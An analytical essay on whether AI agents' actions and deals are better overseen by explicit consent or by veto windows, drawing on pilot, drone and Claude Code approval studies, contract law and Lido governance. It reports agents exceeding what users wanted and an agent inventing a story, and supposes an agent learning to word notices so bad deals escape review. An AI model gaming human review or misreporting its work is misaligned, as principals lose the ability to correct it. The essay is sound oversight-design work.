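Experienced professionals can approve things they would have refused if they had understood them. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descents while responding to air traffic control clearances. Each descent contained a different conflict. Some clearances had incompatible goals, and others were going to be carried out incorrectly by the aircraft's automated systems.

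The pilots often failed to notice the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so let the machine go ahead. They were particularly bad at noticing it when the fault was in how the machine would carry out the clearance, and most likely to miss it when the machine did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attributed this to poor feedback from the system and to the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do.

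This experiment tested only consent, so it can't show whether a veto would have worked better. A pilot who overlooks a conflict when asked to consent would presumably overlook it with a veto too. According to Reynolds, an earlier study by Olson and Sarter found that airline pilots generally preferred consent, but preferred a veto when they were busy, when the task was complex or when time was short. That preference is understandable because a veto takes less work, but a veto would also let the machine act by default when pilots are least likely to notice a problem.

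### Experiments with simulated drones

In the best-known comparison, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had operators supervise up to four simulated drones under manual control, consent or a veto, with decision aids of varying reliability. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, report that consent appeared to give the best performance scores, the most trust and the best situation awareness, an operator's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next.

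Ruff and four colleagues ran a second study in 2004, and later researchers disagree about what it found. Cummings and Mitchell say that it showed no difference between veto and consent. Reynolds says that the veto led to poorer performance and a higher workload. The 2007 review, which Cummings and Mitchell co-wrote, counts both studies in favour of consent. A higher workload would be surprising, because the usual argument for a veto is that it saves effort, although keeping track of several deadlines could take effort too.

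Cummings and Mitchell's experiment is often relevant to arguments about complacency, but it is weak evidence because only three people worked at each of its four levels of automation. The twelve participants, mostly young and with some military, pilot or drone background, each supervised four drones attacking air defences. At the highest level, the software armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action in a box that appeared up to 30 seconds beforehand. Commanders sometimes cancelled a target by chat message, and an operator who overlooked the message could destroy the target anyway.

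Across all four levels, operators wrongly destroyed seven targets in the busier of two 30-minute sessions and one in the quieter session. The operators with the veto box understood the current situation best, but they wrongly destroyed more targets than those at the two middle levels. Cummings and Mitchell suspect that these operators left the firing to the computer without checking it against the latest orders. But the operators with the least help from software also made more of these mistakes than those at the middle levels, and the differences between levels were not statistically significant.

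In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, a longer report on the same 12 people, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) found that the veto group performed best on several measures. A veto could therefore look better on average while allowing more of the rare errors that matter most. The experiment can't show whether requiring consent would have avoided those errors, because none of its four levels simply asked the operator to approve each shot.

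In a cleaner comparison by Reynolds, 24 university students each flew one simulated mission with consent and one with a veto. Software marked suspected threats in 15 images per mission, with its reliability set to 80%. Under consent, the software waited for the student's answer on each image. Under the veto, it went ahead with its own marking after 15 seconds, though the student could press a button to restart the countdown. The students also had to respond to intruding aircraft and a warning light.

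The students processed about 95.5% of the images correctly under both designs, and their ratings of workload and situation awareness did not differ significantly. They took less than four seconds per image on average, so the 15-second deadline seldom mattered. When the software got a fifth of the images wrong, the students corrected roughly three quarters of its mistakes. This is far better than Anthropic's testers did, perhaps because the vehicles' colours showed which were threats and because such frequent mistakes gave the students reason to keep checking.

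A veto can be the better design when delay is dangerous. Kenny and Fern, in *Varying Levels of Automation on UAS Operator Responses to Traffic Resolution Advisories*, asked six licensed pilots to fly a simulated drone through busy airspace near Los Angeles. When another aircraft came too close, a warning system told them to climb or descend. In one condition, software changed the drone's altitude if the pilot neither accepted nor rejected the change within five seconds.

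The pilots complied with 90% of the instructions when they had this veto window, 74% when they had to edit the route by hand, and 64% with a control meant to be quicker. They responded in 3.5 seconds on average with the veto, compared with 11 or 12 seconds with the other two methods. They rated the veto as less physical work than editing by hand, but didn't feel significantly less hurried. Some of the improvement may have come from the software acting when a pilot ran out of time. Every instruction was correct, so the experiment couldn't show whether the pilots would have stopped a bad one.

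### Does a longer window help?

The windows in these experiments lasted five seconds, 15 seconds and up to 30 seconds, but no experiment varied the length while keeping the task the same. Olson and Sarter's finding on time pressure suggests that extra time would help people who are in a hurry. It would probably have helped Reynolds' students little, since on average they answered with 11 seconds to spare. A direct test would randomly assign windows of different lengths and include some wrong proposals.

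More time also does little good if operators have poor information. In the Iraq war, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues say that its operators had about 15 seconds to veto the computer's decision. The operators also had confusing and often incorrect displays and lacked training in a very complex system. Another minute might not have saved the aircraft if the displays still showed them as enemy missiles.

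Requiring a yes doesn't guarantee attention either. The same review describes a 2006 experiment by Dunlap and colleagues, in which automation proposed plans for several combat drones that operators could accept or reject. The operators got used to accepting the plans, which were usually right, and more attacks hit non-targets.

### Approving what an AI agent does

Software developers now make many such decisions in an afternoon. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can run commands and change files on a user's computer, and until August 2026 it normally asked for approval first. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, says users accept 93% of these requests and warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gave the figure as 97%.

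Like a low objection rate, a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of the commands are probably harmless. It is more informative that the same users reject 39% of the agent's plans. Plans are easier to understand than commands, and users have more to say about them. But users may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how many mistakes they catch.

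Anthropic hired 1,053 testers to measure how often people refuse a dangerous request for approval. The testers knew they were in a study, but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after they had already seen 50 or more requests.

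The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had less to lose than developers on their own projects. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing manual approval with its own product. Both are reasons to doubt that the exact figure of 13.6% would hold elsewhere. Still, the rate fell over a session, as we would expect from fatigue, and it was already low at the start, which suggests that fatigue is only part of the problem.

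The replacement, called auto mode, uses software to check each action and block the risky ones. It blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 it let through, so adding them as a second check would have achieved very little.

Anthropic's March article reports a less favourable result for auto mode, which missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. In most of the misses the company examined, the software detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't clearly permit overwriting its history.

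Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the results from the planted commands, because users chose their own mode and flagged sessions are not typical.

Many users had already stopped reviewing commands one at a time. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written rules broad enough to let the agent run almost anything without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approval requests turned off. Asking for approval too often can therefore give people less control than asking rarely, because they turn the requests off or write rules to avoid them.

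On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans, unless the user had set another default. It doesn't give the user a veto window before each action, so it is closer to level 7 than to level 6. It goes back to asking the user after blocking three actions in a row or 20 in one session. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

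### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Experienced users approve fewer individual actions but interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, found that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had used it for around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Meanwhile, interruptions rose from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users. (A turn is the stretch of work the agent does before it stops and hands back to the user.)

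The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, wrote that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The rise is small in percentage points, but the rate nearly doubled. We can't compare this rate with the 3% of approval requests that users reject, because one turn can contain many actions.

One interpretation is that experienced users supervise better. They may have learned which actions are safe, and so can ignore the routine ones and step in when the work goes wrong. This would be similar to how the UK Parliament spends more time debating the few negative instruments its members have picked out.

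But interruptions could rise without users getting better at using their veto. A user who is asked to approve each action can refuse a bad one, whereas a user with automatic approval has to interrupt. Some interruptions only add information or change the task. People who reach 750 sessions also differ from those who give up after ten, and they may take on harder work. Anthropic attributes the trend towards automatic approval partly to growing trust and partly to users adjusting the settings to suit themselves.

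An interruption also comes later than a veto. The agent is already working, and may have deleted the file by the time the user stops it. The user also has to be watching, which is easy during the median turn of about 45 seconds but much less likely during the longest turns. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

On this evidence, experienced users supervise differently, but it is unclear whether they supervise better. To find out, researchers could plant the same harmful actions in the work of new and experienced users and count how many each group stops before the damage is done. They should also track the same people over time, so that they don't mistake less committed users leaving for the remaining users learning.

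### Why contracts are harder to judge

In all the laboratory tests, the researchers knew the right answer in advance, because a drone was attacking a cancelled target or a command was dangerous. A contract may have no right answer on the day the person reviews it. Suppose an AI agent gets the café a lower price for coffee beans by promising to buy 50 kilos a month for two years. The owner reads the deal carefully and is pleased with it. Eight months later, a nearby office building closes and the café needs only 30 kilos a month. It is hard to say whether the owner should have vetoed the deal.

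People also learn less from mistakes that take months to appear. A programmer whose agent deletes the wrong folder may find out within minutes and check more carefully the next day. The café's owner could approve 40 deals before any of them causes trouble. Until then, the owner may trust the agent because nothing has gone wrong, although hardly any of the deals have run long enough for problems to appear.

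The deadlines also differ. A veto window for a contract might last hours or days, giving the principal (the person the agent negotiates for) time to read the terms or ask a lawyer. None of the drone experiments could measure that benefit, or the main risk, which is that the principal is asleep or on holiday when the window closes. Experiments whose participants are always at their desks will tend to make a veto look more like consent than it would be in ordinary life.

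Contracts also involve another party with its own interests, and a seller or its agent may gain from putting a costly term where a tired reader will miss it. Anthropic's planted commands were meant to be recognisable, and the faulty clearances in Olson and Sarter's study weren't designed to deceive anyone. People may therefore catch bad contract terms less often than they catch accidental mistakes.

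Researchers could plant bad clauses in draft agreements and compare how many people catch them when their explicit consent is required and when they have veto windows of different lengths. This would work for harms visible in the text, such as a penalty that the principal had told the agent to refuse. For harms that depend on later events, researchers would have to follow the deals for months or years, and they would still see only the outcomes of deals that went ahead. To learn whether people had vetoed the right deals, they would need to let a random sample of the vetoed deals proceed. Few principals would accept this unless the sums were small or somebody else covered the losses.

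## Would a veto window keep people in control of deals made by AI agents?

A veto window would keep people in control only of the deals they have time to read and know enough to judge. A busy agent can make more deals than its principal can read, and the rest would take effect unread. Requiring explicit consent gives more protection, provided people don't approve unread deals just to clear the queue.

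### Agents haggling over used goods

In December 2025 Anthropic let AI agents trade its employees' belongings for a week (*Project Deal*, 2026). Each of the 69 employees received a $100 budget and spent less than ten minutes telling Claude, the company's AI model, what they wanted to buy and sell and how it should bargain. The agents then posted listings and haggled in a workplace chat channel, and nobody could step in or approve a deal. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees handed over the goods. Anthropic adds that people shouldn't deploy agents this way in the real world.

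The company also ran three practice versions of the market at the same time. In two of them, each employee had an even chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest at the time. For the same item, the stronger agents got about $2.70 more when selling and paid about $2.45 less when buying. The median price was only $12. One broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 with the stronger agent and $38 with the weaker one.

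The employees hardly noticed the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave the stronger model's deals an average of 4.05 and the weaker model's deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had the stronger model in one mixed market and the weaker model in the other, 17 preferred the stronger model's results and 11 preferred the weaker model's, a split that could easily be chance. The employees could see the results of all four markets when they ranked them, which is more information than a principal reviewing a single deal would have.

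A veto window would probably have caught some bad deals and missed others. One agent bought an employee the same snowboard he already owned, which he would have noticed immediately. The bicycle's owner would have seen an offer of $38 for a broken bike, with nothing to suggest that another agent could get $65. People might check a contract worth thousands more carefully than a deal for a colleague's old bike, but they would still need to know what a better agent could have negotiated.

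### Approving limits in advance

Payment firms are building systems that let people approve an agent's limits instead of each deal. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reports that, according to Google, more than 60 firms, including Mastercard and PayPal, supported the launch of its protocol for purchases by AI agents. Under the specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a user who is present sees the final basket and approves that exact purchase. For purchases made while the user is absent, the user signs a set of limits beforehand and the agent signs the purchase itself. The seller and the payment firms then check that the purchase falls within those limits.

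Neither mode has a veto window, since the user has to approve either the purchase or the limits. The specification treats the agent as a possible attacker. Users must give their approval on a screen run by predictable software, not a language model. The specification recommends that the limits expire as soon as the task allows. The agent can't use the same authority for several purchases.

Limits work well for anything the user can write down in advance, such as a maximum price, but they don't stop a poor bargain that falls within them. If the café's owner sets a maximum of £15 a kilo for coffee beans, an agent that pays £14.90 when it could have paid £13 stays within the limit. A veto window would give the owner a chance to stop this purchase, but the employees in Anthropic's experiment were bad at noticing this kind of loss.

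### Why an unreviewed deal is binding

In most of the United States, two people can have a contract that neither of them knows about. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* notes that every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999. Section 14, reproduced in the West Virginia Legislature's *§39A-1-14. Automated transaction*, allows electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". The drafters reasoned that the intention a contract needs comes from a person's decision to program and use the machine.

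The Act lets people undo some of their own mistakes. Someone who types 1,000 instead of 100 on a seller's automated ordering system can undo the order if the system gave them no chance to correct it. They must tell the seller promptly, return or destroy the goods as the seller asks, and not have benefited from them. Sellers can prevent this by showing a confirmation screen. But the rule covers only a human's error in dealing with the other side's machine. If the buyer's own agent orders 1,000, the buyer has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, under which the order is usually much harder to undo.

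Other countries may soon have similar rules. UNCITRAL (2025) published the Model Law on Automated Contracting with a guide, after adopting the law in July 2024. It is a template that binds nobody until a state enacts it. Under Article 5, a court can't refuse to enforce a contract solely because no person reviewed it. Article 7 attributes an automated system's actions to whoever uses the system to perform them, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. An unexpected result doesn't by itself change this. An optional Article 8 helps a principal who couldn't reasonably have expected the action, but only if the other side knew or should have known that the principal didn't expect it. This might cover a small café's order for 50,000 kilos of coffee, but it would not cover a slightly overpriced two-year contract.

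Under these rules, a contract exists once an agent accepts an offer, and a principal who "vetoes" it later may be breaking it. The veto window therefore has to run before the agent accepts, unless the other side agrees that the deal doesn't bind until the window closes. Such an agreement is compatible with UNCITRAL's guide, since Article 5 doesn't override a contractual requirement for human involvement.

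The other side may want something in return for a veto window. Suppose the roaster agrees to sell beans at £14 a kilo and gives the café's owner 24 hours to veto. The owner can veto the deal and ask for a lower price if the market price falls in that time, or keep the deal if it rises. The roaster carries that risk for a day and can reasonably charge for it or ask for the same right to veto.

Business contracts may also rule out some arguments in advance. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers a clause in which both sides promise not to challenge a deal solely because no human supervised it. The text is a working draft that the European Law Institute, an association of lawyers, has not yet approved. It also offers three definitions of an "unexpected outcome", one of which covers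 any action outside the limits the user set. Under this definition, a business would benefit from writing its limits down. A two-year commitment would count as unexpected if the business had told its agent to stay under six months, but probably not if it had never mentioned length.

For consumers, the institute has gone further with a set of rules that its members adopted in April 2025, according to European Law Institute's *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025). According to European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), Article 6 requires the supplier of a digital assistant to let consumers confirm deals, let them object to deals, or let them opt out entirely. Article 22 limits when a consumer is responsible for an assistant that behaves in ways nobody could reasonably expect. Dirk Staudenmayer, a European Commission official,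 warned at the webinar that some of the provisions could be too rigid and discourage innovation.

Article 6 seems too lax about the choice between confirming and objecting. An objection window is fine for an assistant that reorders washing powder, but much riskier for one that changes a family's energy contract while they are away, because the new contract may take effect before they see it.

### Two hundred deals and one reviewer

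Suppose a company's purchasing agent makes 200 deals a day, and 2% of them, or four, are bad. One employee reviews the deals at six minutes each, which comes to 80 in an eight-hour day. If the veto window closes at the end of the day, the other 120 deals take effect unread, including an average of 2.4 bad ones.

These figures optimistically assume that the reviewer takes no breaks, recognises every bad deal and never vetoes a good one. They also assume that the reviewer chooses which deals to read without knowing which are more likely to be bad. If bad deals occur independently of each other, at least one takes effect unread on about 91% of days.

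If the company requires explicit consent, the employee still reads only 80 deals, and either leaves the other 120 waiting or signs them unread.

| Average per day | Veto window | Consent, and unread deals wait | Consent, but the reviewer signs unread deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals read | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Good deals that take effect | 196 | 78.4 | 196 |
| Bad deals that take effect | 2.4 | 0 | 2.4 |
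| Deals left waiting | 0 | 120 | 0 |

By the end of a five-day week, 600 deals are waiting, which would take seven and a half days to read. Many of the offers will have expired by then. A manager who sees this queue will probably tell the reviewer to hurry up, and the results can then shift from those in the middle column to those in the last one. These match the results of the veto window, except that the company now records a human approval for 120 deals a day that nobody read.

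The queue has 49 good deals for each bad one, so making unread deals wait is worthwhile only if an average bad deal costs the company more than 49 times what a good one earns. If a good deal earns £10, a bad deal must cost more than £490 on average.

The company could also hire more reviewers. At £20 an hour, reading the other 120 deals would cost £240 a day and stop 2.4 bad ones, or £100 per bad deal stopped. If bad deals cost more than that, the company should pay for the extra reading under either default. But if reviewers caught only 14% of the bad deals they read, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, stopping each one would cost more than £700. At that catch rate, with only the original reviewer, about 3.8 of the four bad deals would take effect each day under a veto window.

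### What governments have that a lone principal lacks

NATO and the EU rely on silence in much better conditions than these. Governments have staff to read the texts, and they can usually raise complaints before the window opens. The volume is also far lower. The UK Parliament could scrutinise about 1,200 statutory instruments a year, a number the purchasing agent would reach in six days.

Legislators also have opposition parties and affected companies to warn them about a bad text, but the café's owner has nobody in that role. The roaster may know that a clause is bad for the café, but benefits from it and so has no reason to mention it. Other roasters would happily point it out, but they never see the contract.

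Unlike a member of Congress or the European Parliament, the owner can block a deal with a single objection. The owner can also change the agent's instructions or stop using it. An attentive owner with few deals may therefore have more control than a legislature does, but nobody else is there to object when the owner isn't paying attention.

The owner may also have only the agent's notice to go on. If the agent misunderstood a clause while negotiating, it may well describe the clause wrongly in the notice too. Even an owner who reads every notice carefully could then approve the same mistake each time. Agents can also make things up, as one did in Anthropic's experiment when it invented a story about moving into a new home.

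It would be safer for ordinary software to take the main terms directly from the contract than for the agent to describe them. AP2 similarly keeps language models away from the screen where users approve purchases. Software can extract prices, quantities and dates, but a clause whose effect depends on its wording is harder to handle. A second AI system could check the agent's description, though it might share some of the agent's weaknesses.

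### What an agent could learn from vetoes

An agent could learn from its principal's vetoes and stop proposing deals that the principal would reject. This anticipatory adjustment could make silence a meaningful sign of approval. If the principal vetoes two contracts longer than a year, a good agent should infer that the principal dislikes long commitments and look for shorter ones.

But the agent could also learn which bad deals pass unnoticed. Suppose a developer rewards it for every deal that survives the window. Long commitments may survive more often if the notice mentions the discount first or arrives late on a Friday. The agent could settle on these habits without intending to deceive anyone, because it is rewarded for whatever reduces vetoes.

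Vetoes would fall in both cases. In the 200-deal example, the reviewer starts with an average of 1.6 vetoes a day. Suppose this drops to 0.4:

- The agent may have improved, so that only 0.5% of its deals are bad. There is then one bad deal a day, and on average 0.6 take effect.
- The agent may be no better, but its notices now hide the problem so well that the reviewer catches only a quarter of the bad deals in the pile. Four deals a day are still bad, and 3.6 take effect.

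The second company has six times as many bad deals in force, but its veto record looks the same. Checking a random sample of unvetoed deals would reveal the difference, provided that someone reads the full contracts instead of the agent's notices and the agent can't predict which deals the company will pick. Developers also shouldn't treat the lack of a veto as proof that a deal was good when they train the agent, because the agent would then learn partly from its principal's inattention.

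### Where each default works best

A veto window works best for many small, similar deals that are easy to undo. If an agent buys cleaning supplies for 50 offices, a late order is a nuisance and a slightly bad price costs a few pounds. Asking a reviewer to approve each order would take attention they could spend on larger contracts. People who face constant approval requests may also turn them off, as many programmers have done, so a veto window they use could give them more control than requests they disable.

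Explicit consent is most useful when deals are few, large or hard to reverse. It protects a principal who is ill, on holiday or behind on email. It also helps if someone has tampered with the agent, since a flood of fraudulent deals would sit in the queue and do no harm. The argument for explicit consent is much weaker if the principal has too many deals to read, because people under pressure tend to approve deals.

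The company could also combine them by making silence mean refusal only for deals with certain features. These might include commitments longer than six months, automatic renewal, exclusivity, personal guarantees and a supplier the company hasn't used before. All other deals would go through a veto window.

Suppose 30 of the 200 deals contain a listed term, including three of the four bad deals. The reviewer reads these 30 first, which takes three hours, and then has time for 50 of the other 170. On average, 0.7 bad deals a day now take effect unread instead of 2.4, almost entirely because the reviewer chooses what to read, and no good deal has to wait.

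The result depends on how good the list is. If it catches only one of the four bad deals, 2.1 still take effect, which is barely better than before. Sellers who learn what is on the list may move their profit to other terms, for example by offering a five-month contract with an expensive delivery charge. Somebody also has to detect the listed terms, even though a lawyer can write automatic renewal in many ways. Still, this seems the best option for a principal with too many deals to review. The list should change as the company finds out which deals it regrets.

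### Lido's Easy Track

Lido, a service that pools people's cryptocurrency to earn returns on it, has used an objection window for routine decisions for years. Holders of its LDO tokens govern it, with votes in proportion to their holdings. According to Lido's *Guide to Easy Track*, they used to vote yes or no on everything, and it was often hard to get enough voters to pass decisions that affected only a few people.

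Low turnout is still a problem in the ordinary votes. In July 2025, nikita.p reported in *Establishment of Lido Ecosystem BORG Foundation as a Lido-DAO-Adjacent Foundation* (2025) that about 50.9 million tokens had been voted in favour and three against. The proposal nearly failed because of low turnout, as the yes votes came to 5.09% of all tokens and Lido requires 5%.

Under Easy Track, a motion passes unless holders of 0.5% of all tokens (five million) object within 72 hours. Lido's design proposal, *LIP-3*, describes the design as "Easy to start – easy to reject". It rules out raising the objection threshold above 5% or cutting the window below 48 hours. Lido's *Optimizing DAO Governance with Easy Track* says that if enough holders object, the system alerts key people so that they can discuss the motion more widely.

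According to Lido (2023), motion 309 opened on 30 January 2023, drew no objections, and took effect 15 minutes after its 72-hour objection window ended. One motion isn't enough to establish the objection rate. Anyone could calculate the rate from Lido's archive of enacted and rejected motions, but a low rate wouldn't show whether holders had read the motions.

Lido restricts what an Easy Track motion can do, so the system doesn't have to rely on holders reading every motion. According to Lido, only authorised addresses, usually belonging to committees, can start one. The software also limits how much money each recipient can receive in a quarter. In a proposal hosted by Goverland, a site for following such votes, Lido contributors asked to raise one company's limit from 1.5 million to 7 million dollar-linked tokens. They explained that holders approve the funding in separate yes votes. Approval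 by silence therefore mostly covers when and how committees spend money that holders have already approved.

A company could copy this by explicitly approving a budget and a list of suppliers, then letting individual orders go through unless someone objects. Objecting would be easier than it is for Lido's token holders, because the company's reviewer could stop a deal alone, while someone with 5,000 LDO tokens needs 999 others with the same holding to stop a motion.

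Easy Track also has a weakness that the company should not copy. An ordinary Lido vote now takes five days, so an Easy Track motion can start up to two days after a related vote and still finish first. The contributors who lengthened the ordinary votes accepted this risk in their proposal on Goverland. An agent could cause the same problem by using a veto window to sign a contract for a year's supply of beans while the café's owner is still deciding whether to change roasters. The agent should hold back any small deal that would settle a larger question still awaiting explicit approval.

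### Choosing the settings of a veto window

If the veto window starts when the agent sends a notice, a principal on holiday can lose the right to object without knowing it. Starting the window when the principal confirms receipt solves this. A principal who reads the notice and is happy with the deal can still approve it by staying silent. If nobody opens the notice, the deal never takes effect, and it should lapse after a fixed number of days so that the seller isn't left waiting.

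Confirmed notice doesn't help a reviewer who has too much to read. In the 200-deal example, the clock would never start on 120 of the deals, so they would wait in the same queue as under explicit consent. If the reviewer could confirm all 200 notices with one click, the result would be the same as with the original veto window. Each notice should need its own confirmation, even though this is annoying.

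A right to extend the window is useful for the occasional deal that needs a lawyer. The company should use it sparingly, because each extension leaves the seller uncertain about the price for another day. Extensions also can't solve overload, since 120 more unread deals arrive every day. Lido has a separate system for larger decisions, in which objections lengthen the delay. A proposal normally waits three days, but Lido blocks it for 5 to 45 days once enough people with cryptocurrency in the pool object. A company with several reviewers could similarly let one reviewer's doubt extend the window, giving the others time to look at the deal.

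A veto window can cause harmful delays even when nobody objects. When Lido contributors proposed moving control of one list to Easy Track, they acknowledged on Goverland that nobody would be able to change the list immediately any more. An agent that has found a cheap flight may lose it during a 72-hour window. For urgent purchases, limits approved in advance seem better than a shorter window, because a person would have little chance to object within a few minutes.

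The most direct way to prevent overload is to limit how many deals can be pending at once. If the reviewer can read 80 deals a day and the window lasts a day, the limit should be 80. The agent then has to choose which deals are worth proposing, and the reviewer can spend six minutes on each. The company loses about as many good deals as it would if it left them in a queue, but it avoids the queue and the temptation to sign everything in it.

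Lido allows 20 active motions, which works out at fewer than seven new ones a day. Such limits will probably be hard to keep low, because the people who make proposals want to run more at once. In March 2023, when the limit was 12, token holders voted on whether to raise it to 16 or 24. Lido's *Increasing number of active Easy Track motions run simultaneously* (2023) shows that the vote fell short of the required turnout by 0.14% of all tokens, but the limit has since gone up. A company would face the same pressure each time the limit stopped its agent from proposing a good deal it had found.

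Someone also needs a duty to review each deal. Merger review works partly because it is officials' job to examine each deal, whereas Lido token holders have no duty to object. The company should name a reviewer for each deal and record whether that person opened the contract. It could also include a few fake bad deals to measure how many the reviewer catches. The duty is unfair, and probably useless, if the reviewer has 200 deals to read and time for only 80. It also shouldn't fall on someone whose bonus depends on the number of deals.

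The terms should stay fixed while the window is open, and any change should restart the window. Lido's *Moving To Two-Phase Voting* describes how an attacker could wait until an ordinary vote was about to close and then vote with a large block of tokens before anyone could react. Lido responded by reserving the last 48 hours of each vote for objections. An agent or a seller could similarly change a clause an hour before the deadline, after the reviewer has read the draft.

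The reviewer should also be able to pause all pending deals at once. Bad deals often have a common cause, such as an agent that misreads prices in euros, so they may come in batches. A reviewer who finds three of these in a morning would do much more good by pausing all pending deals than by vetoing only those three. Lido can pause Easy Track in this way in an emergency.

None of these settings helps with a deal that looks good during the window and turns out badly later. When the nearby office closes after eight months, the café can't use 20 of the 50 kilos of beans it has to buy each month under its two-year contract. At £13 a kilo, that costs £260 a month, or £4,160 over the remaining 16 months. A right to leave on a month's notice would cut this to £260. The roaster would want to be paid for that right, perhaps an extra 50p a kilo, or £25 a month. If the office stayed open, the café would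 spend £600 over the two years on a right it never used.
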